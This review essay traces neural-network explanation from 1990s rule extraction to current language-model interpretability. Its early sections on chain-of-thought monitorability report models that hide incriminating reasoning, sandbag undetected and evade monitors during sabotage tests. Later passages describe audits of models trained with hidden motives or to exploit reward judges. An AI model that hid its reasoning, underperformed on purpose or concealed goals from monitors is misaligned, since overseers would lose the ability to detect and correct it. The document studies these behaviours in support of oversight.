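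In a transformer, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model has to output a result as a token to bring it from the last layer back to the first. Suppose the layers can carry out at most three steps in sequence. A calculation of nine steps, each depending on the one before, then takes three passes, and the model has to output at least two intermediate results as tokens, which are part of the calculation.

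Hint tests rarely require a model to write out its reasoning, because it can adopt a suggested answer in one pass. Low scores on these tests therefore do not show that the written reasoning is uninformative when a task takes many steps. Even on such tasks, the text may omit part of the reasoning or use words in ways that people cannot interpret. Korbak and colleagues thought that current models mostly use words as people do, because they learned from human writing.

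A chain of thought can also be useful without being a full explanation. Developers use automated monitors to check the text for signs of misbehaviour, and it has sometimes included stated intentions to cheat on a task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed having a language model rate the text's legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

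Korbak and colleagues warned that training could make the text less informative. If developers reward only the final answer, the chain of thought resembles a hidden layer in that it has no target values and training changes it only to improve the result. If they also reward reasoning that looks acceptable, the model can earn the reward by changing what it writes without changing what it does. Rewarding answers that look good may have a similar but weaker effect, because the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning. Long training on results alone might also make the text drift away from readable language.

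OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested. OpenAI cautioned that its findings came largely from such tests, but *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card as reporting a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests too. OpenAI had seen no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary text, and it reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. It concluded that auditors also need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

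Astra's use of a looped transformer caused a further dispute. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more steps before it has to write anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the safety experts who objected were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had contributed to the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

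### Asking a model about its own activations

A chain of thought is still text that the model produces, and it may not reflect the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put a known state into Claude models and tested whether they could report it. He recorded a model's activations for a prompt about a word and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a direction representing that word. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

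A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say "yes", and found that they did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Injecting random directions led the model to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, and only at a much greater strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which also studied injected concepts, told the model in its prompt that half the trials would be controls, so "no" was as reasonable an answer as "yes".

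Most trials still failed. In one of them, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. He could not verify the further details the model gave, such as how the injected thought felt.

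In another experiment, Lindsey came closer to asking the model for a reason. He inserted the word "bread" into its reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident, but when he had also injected the direction for "bread" into its earlier activations, it called the word intentional. Its account of its intentions therefore depended partly on those activations. Lindsey had inserted the word in both cases, however, so the model was wrong to call it intentional.

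*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputed the related claim that a model has privileged access to its own internal states, a claim based on studies that train models to describe activations. A model may explain its own activations better than another model can simply because it already works with the same kind of vector. This is a stronger objection to calling the ability introspection than to using it for explanation. The bigger problem for explanation is that naming one planted concept in a fifth of trials is far from accounting for a decision.

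### Translating activations into words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. Their method puts placeholder tokens in the question and adds the activation v to each placeholder's own vector h:

h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

which first scales v to the length of h. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about a model's hidden instructions or about the words next to those that produced the activations.

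One test used models trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. On another secret-keeping task, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. On three of four kinds of task, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only questioned the model.

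An oracle's answer can also be a guess that doesn't depend on the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that a method could do well on a common test without access to the internals of the model being described. The descriptions often reflected knowledge stored in the describing model rather than in the other model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle further on the activations it was meant to read could leave it unable to detect particular concepts.

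*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need questions with known answers. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation h. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², and the text serves the same role as the latents in a sparse autoencoder. The descriptions are a few paragraphs long, whereas the Jacobian lens gives single words.

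They scored reconstruction as

1 − (average squared error / average squared error from always predicting the mean activation).

If the two errors are 3 and 10, the score is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation. To test whether the descriptions had become a code that only the models could read, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seemed to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

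The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in their original language.

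Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reported a test on a model in which researchers had planted a hidden motive. Without access to the model's training data, automated auditors that could read the descriptions identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools. The descriptions also suggested that Claude believed it was being tested on 26 per cent of problems in a common programming test, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Nobody can check these rates against what the model represented, but they generally fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic.

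The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64 per cent of claims about the theme were plausible but only 24 per cent of claims about details. Its own experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, raises a more serious doubt about whether a good reconstruction score shows that the descriptions are accurate. The researchers started one autoencoder on Claude's usual summaries and another on summaries they had told Claude to make false. After training, the autoencoders' reconstruction scores were 0.70 and 0.68, although 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims were implausible. The share of plausible claims from the first autoencoder also fell during training, from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

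One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and an autoencoder started on only the final paragraph of the normal summaries reached 0.67. Sparse autoencoders had likewise rebuilt artificial data well without finding its true features. But the small model's descriptions were much less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, so the result may not apply equally to larger models.

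In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found better evidence that descriptions can reveal useful information. Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language or the period of a book more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Rewarding true claims for a short period at the end of training also made the descriptions more accurate. But longer training made them worse for some purposes, even while reconstruction of the activations improved.

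Bazzani and Mossing also returned to misleading hints. They had a language model judge from a description whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Its success rate stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method raised it much. They suggested that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three activation-reading tools could help predict if editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. When the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause only 0.6 per cent of the time. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the concept that the edit removed or altered and the behaviour, but did not make clear whether one had caused the other.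 The researchers still had to edit the prompt and run the model again to find out.

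## How explanations have been judged

By 1995 there were enough rule-extraction methods that engineers needed a common way to compare them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed one in the survey that also listed the field's aims. Later writers call it the ADT classification, after their initials.

### The 1995 classification

El Mekkaoui and colleagues list its five dimensions:

- **Form of the rules.** A method may produce plain if-then rules, counting rules, fuzzy rules, or oblique rules, whose conditions are weighted sums such as "2x + 3y is below 5".
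- **Translucency.** This is how far a method looks inside the network. Besides decompositional and pedagogical methods there are eclectic ones, which examine the units but write rules that link inputs directly to outputs.
- **Portability.** Fu's KT needed large input weights set before training, so an engineer could not apply it to a network that someone else had already trained. TREPAN works on any classifier.
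- **Quality of the rules.** This has four measures of its own: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility.
- **Algorithmic complexity.** This is how fast the computation grows with the size of the network.

Diederich reports two complexity results by Golea besides the proof about the smallest set of if-then rules. An early query method by Craven and Shavlik can take more than polynomial time in the worst case, and finding the best counting rule is hard even for a single-layer network.

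The categories never had sharp boundaries. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, classed Thrun's interval method as pedagogical, although the method also fits the definition of eclectic.

In 1998 the three researchers and Golea extended the classification to recurrent networks and to explanations other than rules, such as finite automata, in *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998). According to Zhou, this required a fourth kind of translucency, called compositional. Giles and colleagues, for example, had divided the hidden space into boxes, and each state of their automaton stood for a pattern across all the hidden units. Their method was not decompositional, because they had not combined rules written for single units, and it was not pedagogical, because they had used the hidden activations. Tickle and colleagues also called for a consistent theory to connect scattered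 experimental results.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Zhou gives the usual definitions of the first two measures. Let h(x) be the correct answer for a case x, f_N(x) the network's answer and f_R(x) the answer from the rules. Over a set of test cases,

accuracy = 1 − probability that f_R(x) ≠ h(x)

fidelity = 1 − probability that f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x).

Suppose there are 100 test cases and two classes, the network is right on 90 cases, and the rules agree with it on 95. On each of the five disagreements, exactly one of them is right. The accuracy of the rules depends on where those five cases fall:

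| Disagreements where the network is right | Disagreements where the network is wrong | Accuracy of the rules | Network's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% | 5 of 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 91% | 7 of 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 85% | 10 of 10 |

A fidelity of 95 per cent is therefore compatible with rules that are clearly better than the network or clearly worse.

Zhou called the conflict between the two measures the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network makes a mistake, the rules must either repeat it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Depending on its settings, his extraction program could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, and the 1995 measures provided no basis for choosing between them.

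He argued that researchers had confused two goals. Some wanted an accurate, readable classifier and used the network as a tool for getting one. In his view, they should ignore fidelity, because nobody will use the network afterwards. Others wanted to understand the network itself. They should ignore accuracy, because rules that are more accurate than the network cannot be showing how it works.

An engineer who wants to find a network's faults needs more than Zhou's remedy, because all three rows of the table have the same fidelity. The engineer also has to measure agreement on the network's mistakes alone, as Towell and Shavlik did.

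Average agreement can be even more misleading when one class is rare. Diederich and colleagues trained a support vector machine, another kind of opaque classifier, to detect an emotion in business news articles from the Persian Gulf. They then fitted a decision tree to its answers on 120 articles, only eight of which it had put in the target category. On articles left out of the fitting, the tree agreed with the classifier 86.7 per cent of the time but misclassified nearly all of the target cases, while a rule that always answered "other" would have agreed 93.3 per cent of the time.

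### Consistency and comprehensibility

Rules are consistent if networks from different training runs yield rule sets that classify new cases in the same way. Two rule sets can therefore be consistent even if they rely on different features. For example, Mozer and Smolensky's networks for telling trains apart could use either of two pairs of features. If either pair was enough to classify new trains correctly, rules based on one pair would be consistent with rules based on the other.

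Consistency can also conflict with fidelity. Suppose training a network twice gives two versions that each classify 90 of 100 two-class cases correctly, with no errors in common. The two versions disagree on 20 cases, so rules with perfect fidelity to each must disagree on the same 20. An extraction method that produced the same rules from both would score better on consistency because it missed this difference.

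The 1995 measure of comprehensibility was the size of the rule set, meaning the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Size depends partly on notation. One counting rule with three conditions describes the example unit's vote, but so do three if-then rules with six conditions in total. Diederich noted that one can often exchange a few long rules for many short ones, and he doubted that the smallest set always explains best. He thought it was difficult to judge the quality of rules without knowing what the user needs to find out.

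Another of Diederich's examples shows how little we can learn from the size of a rule set. A classifier identified the author of an article from word frequencies, and seven rules with 17 conditions described it with a training error of 2.3 per cent. One rule attributes an article to the target author if "market" is rare enough and "number" common enough. Diederich rated the rules as high in quality. But anyone can apply the rule about "market" and "number" without learning anything about how the author writes, and Diederich had complained that rules about words out of context are hard for people to understand.

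### Faithful or merely convincing

The vocabulary of the 1990s has only partly carried over. El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare translucency to the present distinction between model-specific methods, which need a certain kind of model, and model-agnostic ones, which work on any. Elsewhere in their review, they compare portability to this distinction instead. Translucency and portability usually go together, but not always. For example, integrated gradients needs a model's derivatives, not just its outputs, but its scores depend only on the function the network computes, and it works on any model that has derivatives.

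Faithfulness appears to have succeeded fidelity as a criterion. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They warned against using people's ratings to measure faithfulness, because the raters don't know how the model reached its answer. They also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since almost any explanation has a counterexample showing that it is not completely faithful.

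An explanation can have perfect fidelity, meaning it matches all of a network's outputs, without being faithful to how the network produces them. Suppose two networks both answer "yes" when an odd number of their three inputs are on. One counts the inputs that are on. The other has a separate hidden unit for each of the four patterns that should give "yes". The rule "yes if an odd number are on" matches every output of both networks, but it describes only the first one's method. If an engineer removes one of the pattern units from the second network, the network will fail on exactly one pattern, which the rule gives no reason to expect.

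Plausibility was not one of the four measures of 1995. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) used the word in a similar sense, for how likely a user is to accept a model, and distinguished it from comprehensibility and justifiability. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling ones on even-numbered days is very easy to apply, but it is hard to justify because it conflicts with what people know about the weather.

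Others complained that the field lacked clear aims. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers used "interpretability" for several properties, and he asked them to say which one they meant and why it was needed. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, experts use the explanations in their real work. In the next, ordinary people do simplified tasks. The last replaces people with a formal substitute, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this level appropriate mainly when earlier studies with people had validated the substitute. The number of rules is another such substitute, and researchers had relied on it for years before anyone validated it. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's remark in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller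 models more comprehensible.

### Tests with people

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of presenting a classifier: decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and oblique rules. According to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), the participants were business students who had not used any of the formats before. The students classified cases, checked whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and decided whether two classifiers were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, which they also voted the easiest to use.

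This was an awkward result for a field that had mostly produced rules and trees, but it did not hold for every task. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports a study of investment decisions in which people did better with trees than with hierarchical tables. In another study, people who had to find particular conditions did better with structured text than with either. The paper also warns that lists of more than about ten rules can become surprisingly daunting, and ECLAIRE's lists were several times longer than that.

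Piltaver and colleagues examined trees more closely, using 69 respondents, 98 questions and trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Respondents had to classify cases, explain and check classifications, and discover patterns. The most important influence on how well they did was how far down the tree they had to read to answer the question, rather than the tree's size. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most questions end near the top. This supports TREPAN's method of making the most useful distinctions first, although Craven and Shavlik had defended their trees by counting nodes.

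Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people which rules they preferred instead of testing whether people could use the rules. They recruited 390 people through a crowdsourcing site and collected nearly 3,000 judgments. Participants usually compared a short rule with a longer one that applied to about as many cases, and said which was more plausible. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities. Participants showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four domains they somewhat preferred longer ones.

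The researchers related this preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to consider a detailed statement more probable than a more general one that it implies. They had deliberately chosen topics on which participants could not reliably judge whether a rule was true, and told them they did not have to check. The result is therefore good evidence about what persuades people who have not tested an explanation. It does not show that longer rules are easier to apply, or that specialists would share the preference.

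In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested understanding directly by measuring whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's answers. The participants were students with some training in computer science or statistics, and the classifiers classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes. In one test, students studied examples with explanations, then predicted the classifier's answers for new cases without explanations. In the other, they saw a case with the classifier's answer and an explanation, then predicted its answer to an edited version of the case.

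Several precautions made the test harder than earlier ones. Hase and Bansal compared each student's predictions before and after the explanations, to separate the effect of the explanations from that of seeing examples. Students had to answer every question, whereas those in the *Anchors* study could say "I don't know". The test also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers by the classifier. Without this balance, students could predict a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time with 90 per cent accuracy by giving the correct answer to every question, even if they had learned nothing about the classifier.

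Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and collected more than 2,000 predictions. They found clear benefits only from LIME on the income data and from a method that compared cases with typical examples, which helped students predict the effect of edits. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them. This is the strongest reason not to measure understanding by asking users which explanation they like.

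*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with supporting explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong, so a convincing explanation can do harm. They relied less on wrong answers if the explanation contained inconsistencies or if the model gave sources. The explanations were ordinary text from the model rather than an analysis of its activations, but this is the kind of explanation most users see.

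In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested specialists on a task closer to real work. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated judges that developers use to score answers during training, and to conceal this aim. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights and training data and could use sparse autoencoders, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. This is the kind of evaluation Doshi-Velez and Kim had ranked highest, but four teams are a small sample. The successful teams also had the training data, so the comparison does not show how much analyzing the model's activations contributed.

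### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019 researchers studying similar models disagreed publicly about whether attention weights explain a model's answers. The weights are easy to present as an explanation because a program can shade each word by the weight it received. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against treating them as one. They found that in recurrent networks for classifying texts and answering questions, attention weights generally correlated only weakly with derivatives and with the effect of removing words. They also often found very different weights that left the answer almost unchanged.

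An invented example shows what this second test measures. Three words have the values 1, 1 and 0, and the output is the sum of each value times its attention weight. The output is 0.9 whether the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 or 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If an explanation must be the only one compatible with the output, the first set of weights fails. But the first set is informative about how the model reached 0.9 in this case, because setting the first word's value to zero would reduce the output to 0.1, while doing the same to the second would reduce it only to 0.8.

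Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, although a trained model has to use one procedure to produce the weights for all texts. They trained whole models to match the original models' answers while using different attention weights. They then used both sets of weights to guide a simpler classifier that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped it more, so they had captured something useful about the words. On some datasets, however, giving every word the same weight worked almost as well as learned attention, so the learned weights could explain little there.

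Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's answer depends on the definition of explanation. Weights can give one plausible account of an answer without giving the only faithful one, so both sides' measurements could be correct. Even under the looser definition, the weights can mislead, because a recurrent network's activation at one word also contains information about neighbouring words. For example, a high weight at "good" may reflect the "not" before it.

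In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues showed why the stricter definition matters to auditors. They trained models to put very little attention on words that revealed a person's gender while still using those words to predict the person's occupation. People who saw the attention weights were less likely to suspect that the model relied on gender. A uniqueness test might have warned them, but showing that the predictions depended on the gendered words would have required removing those words.

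### Benchmarks with known answers

Most disputes over faithfulness persist because nobody knows the true explanation. One solution is to build a network around a known procedure. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what every part does. These weights differ from those that training produces, so a method that succeeds on them might fail on trained networks. InterpBench, from 2024, made the test more realistic by training transformers while forcing them to follow a known circuit.

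The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, includes an InterpBench model alongside ordinary language models. It has four tasks, among them arithmetic and the task of deciding whether Mary or John receives the drink. One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. For a circuit C, it calculates

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

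where m is performance on the task, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced by activations from other inputs. It does this for circuits of many sizes and combines the results.

The scores can be combined in two ways, because researchers may want different things. One measure rewards performance, and the other measures distance from the model's own behaviour, for which the ideal score is 1. For example, a circuit that leaves out the heads that work against the right answer can do better than the model and score 1.2. This is an excellent result on the first measure but 0.2 away from the ideal on the second. The difference between the measures is close to Zhou's distinction between using a network and understanding it, although no influence is documented. The best circuit-finding methods either estimated the effect of patching from derivatives or learned which connections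 to keep. One of the strongest averaged derivatives, a technique taken from integrated gradients.

The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value. When the model adds 36 and 59, for example, this could be the 1 that a person would carry. If a method has located it, replacing it with the value from a sum with nothing to carry should change the answer from 95 to 85. Methods that learned a direction from examples of the desired effect did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's individual units, which agrees with the comparisons of autoencoders and probes.

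The benchmark's answers are more certain for the InterpBench model than for the others, because only that model has a circuit its builders put there. For the ordinary models, the researchers had to propose the intermediate values themselves, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic shows that a model may not add in the way people expect. A low score can therefore mean that the method missed the value or that the model never computed it. A high score does not prove that an explanation is right if the method was trained to produce the desired change, since it may have found a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

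## How the research communities and their goals changed

In 1996 enough researchers were working on rule extraction to hold two workshops. The first was at the University of Sussex, where Golea presented his proof that finding the smallest set of rules is NP-hard. Andrews and Diederich edited its papers. The second was in December at NIPS, one of the main conferences on neural networks. Lazzaro's *NIPS 96 Call for Papers/Workshops* listed rule extraction among the topics of earlier years and asked organisers for open or controversial questions. The group at Queensland University of Technology, where Andrews, Diederich and Tickle worked, published the papers from the NIPS workshop, and one of its own reports that year had eight authors.

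### The decline of rule extraction and its return

The review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues covers 89 papers on extracting rules from feedforward networks. The dates of 88 of them show how the field shrank and recovered:

| Years | Papers | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1999 | 40 | 3.3 |
| 2000–2009 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 2010–2015 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2016–2021 | 22 | 3.7 |

El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggested that reduced interest in neural networks possibly caused the decline. This explanation fits the 2000s, when many researchers preferred support vector machines, but not the years from 2010 to 2015. Only three of the papers are from those six years, even though interest in networks grew quickly after a deep network won the best-known image-recognition competition by a wide margin in 2012.

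Part of the fall comes from what the review counted. It left out recurrent networks, fuzzy rules and other kinds of classifier, so a researcher who moved to support vector machines was no longer counted, even while still working on rule extraction. Diederich was one of them, and by 2008 he was applying the aims and criteria of 1995, almost unchanged, to support vector machines.

The methods were also poorly suited to the new problems. Most were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers and a modest number of meaningful inputs. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and a rule about single pixels tells a reader very little. Diederich had noticed this difficulty with support vector machines before deep learning became popular. He observed that they were designed for text, speech and images, but that most studies extracted rules from them on standard datasets with few features,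 and he called the results "not very meaningful".

Researchers inside the field had doubts too. When the Queensland group reviewed about ten years of work in 2000, one of its main open questions was how to tell which problems suited these techniques better than a decision tree learned directly from the data. If the tree is just as accurate, nobody needs to train a network and then extract rules from it. That July, a conference panel in Como that included Lee Giles debated whether connectionism allowed anyone to read rules from a network at all.

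Diederich responded to these difficulties by treating explanation as a dialogue with someone who needs information. This changed the goal from finding the best rule set to answering a particular person's question. One classifier can yield many rule sets, and he suggested judging them as people judge a search engine, by precision and recall. Precision would be the share of extracted rule sets that meet the user's need, and recall the share of all useful rule sets that the method extracts. Recall would be hard to measure, since nobody has a list of every useful rule set.

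### Explainable AI

In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began the largest organised return to that goal, a four-year programme called Explainable AI. Much of the research that followed took the programme's name, often shortened to XAI. The programme aimed to produce models that people could understand, trust to the right degree and manage, without losing much accuracy. It funded new explanation methods and psychological research on what makes an explanation work, and it required the teams to test their systems with users.

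In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning, who started the programme, and his colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Physicians had expressed a similar preference in Teach and Shortliffe's survey. Gunning and his colleagues also reported that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and that the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse.

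The new field mostly explained one decision at a time. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, which became standard in explainable AI, all start from an individual case. By contrast, 78 of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues distinguished described a network's behaviour as a whole, and the other three explained individual cases. Explanations of single decisions suit someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, but they are less useful to an engineer who wants to know, as the Queensland group did, where a network will fail next.

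### Two groups studying language models

Linguists and computer scientists who worked on language formed a separate group. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this group to 2016, when Linzen and colleagues, among others, began to look for grammar in recurrent networks. BlackboxNLP, a workshop for such studies, first met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. In 2020 the association gave the subject its own track at the main conference.

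The name "mechanistic interpretability" came from research on images. Chris Olah coined it and first used it publicly in a series of articles that he and others at OpenAI began in March 2020. Machine learning was then mostly about images. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at a major 2020 conference cited the main computer vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. Interpreting an image network usually meant making a saliency map, and researchers had begun to doubt those maps. Olah has confirmed that he chose the new name to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps.

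In 2021 Olah and several colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. They described their aim as reverse engineering, like recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The Queensland group's successors in rule extraction had used nearly the same comparison when Diederich wrote of "decompiling" a network, though no influence is documented.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use:

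- In the narrow technical sense, the research must find causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through a network's internal representations.
- In the broad technical sense, it can be any study of a network's activations or weights.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever members of the mechanistic interpretability community produce.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on interpretability, especially of language models.

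By these definitions, Elman's tree of words is mechanistic in the second sense but not the first, because he never intervened on the network. The experiments in which Mozer and Smolensky removed hidden units come much closer to meeting the first definition. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this definition would exclude most early work in mechanistic interpretability.

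The two groups differed more in background than in method. Many members of the newer group came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning. They joined because they thought that advanced AI might threaten humanity and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared their work mainly on blogs and forums and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous advances in AI. As a result, many researchers in the older group did not know the newer group existed.

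The two groups later grew closer. Charities had given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability and new students were keen to work on it, so members of the older group increasingly adopted the name too. But they still made more use of linguistics, which had also been Elman's subject, and of automata theory, the subject of work by Weiss and colleagues and by Merrill and Tsilivis. Wiegreffe, who had co-written *Attention is not not Explanation*, and Saphra both tell this history from the language researchers' side.

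### The charge of rediscovery

When the newer group began to publish at academic conferences, critics complained that it ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was once again the time of year to reinvent probing. These complaints were social media posts, and most judged a single paper without a detailed comparison.

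Saphra and Wiegreffe gave firmer evidence, pointing out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. One guide, by Neel Nanda, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although Vig and colleagues had used it on language models in 2020. But some researchers in the group did credit earlier work. Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit in GPT-2, presented path patching as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' method.

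The language researchers' history was also short, starting 25 years after Elman tracked whether a subject was singular or plural through his network's hidden patterns. Researchers had also duplicated each other's work long before the split. In 1990 Baba, Enbutu and Yoda proposed a "causal index" for a network trained on records from an industrial plant. They multiplied the weights along each path from an input to an output and added up the products. For a network with one hidden layer, this index is the same as the connection-weight measure that Olden and colleagues recommended to ecologists in 2004.

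One reply to the charge is that the newer researchers tested their claims more strictly. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that mechanistic interpretability was new in computer vision, and that its studies of attention checked their results with causal experiments more often than earlier ones had. They also credit it with an advance on induction heads, where Olah's colleagues explained how pairs of attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence such as "ABABA" with "B". Earlier researchers had catalogued single heads that behaved predictably. Causal experiments were already in use, however. Mozer and Smolensky removed units in 1989, and Giulianelli and colleagues altered activations in 2018.

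The argument from scale is stronger, because the networks from which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues extracted rules had at most a few hundred hidden units, whereas Anthropic's transcoders have millions of features. No method from the 1990s could have handled that many parts. But scale does not justify ignoring old objections. Years earlier, researchers who used probes had found that some of their methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues later found much the same problem with sparse autoencoders when they compared trained models with random ones. Researchers who knew the older studies would have had a reason to make that comparison on large models sooner.

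### What became of the aims of 1995

Explanation for users has become partly a legal matter. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since May 2018. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that it would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the law explicitly mentions such a right only in its preamble, which is not binding. The binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the three took to mean a general description of the system.

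The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. In 1989, Gilbert had made the same complaint about the traces of expert systems. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company can find that out by querying the model, without examining its internals.

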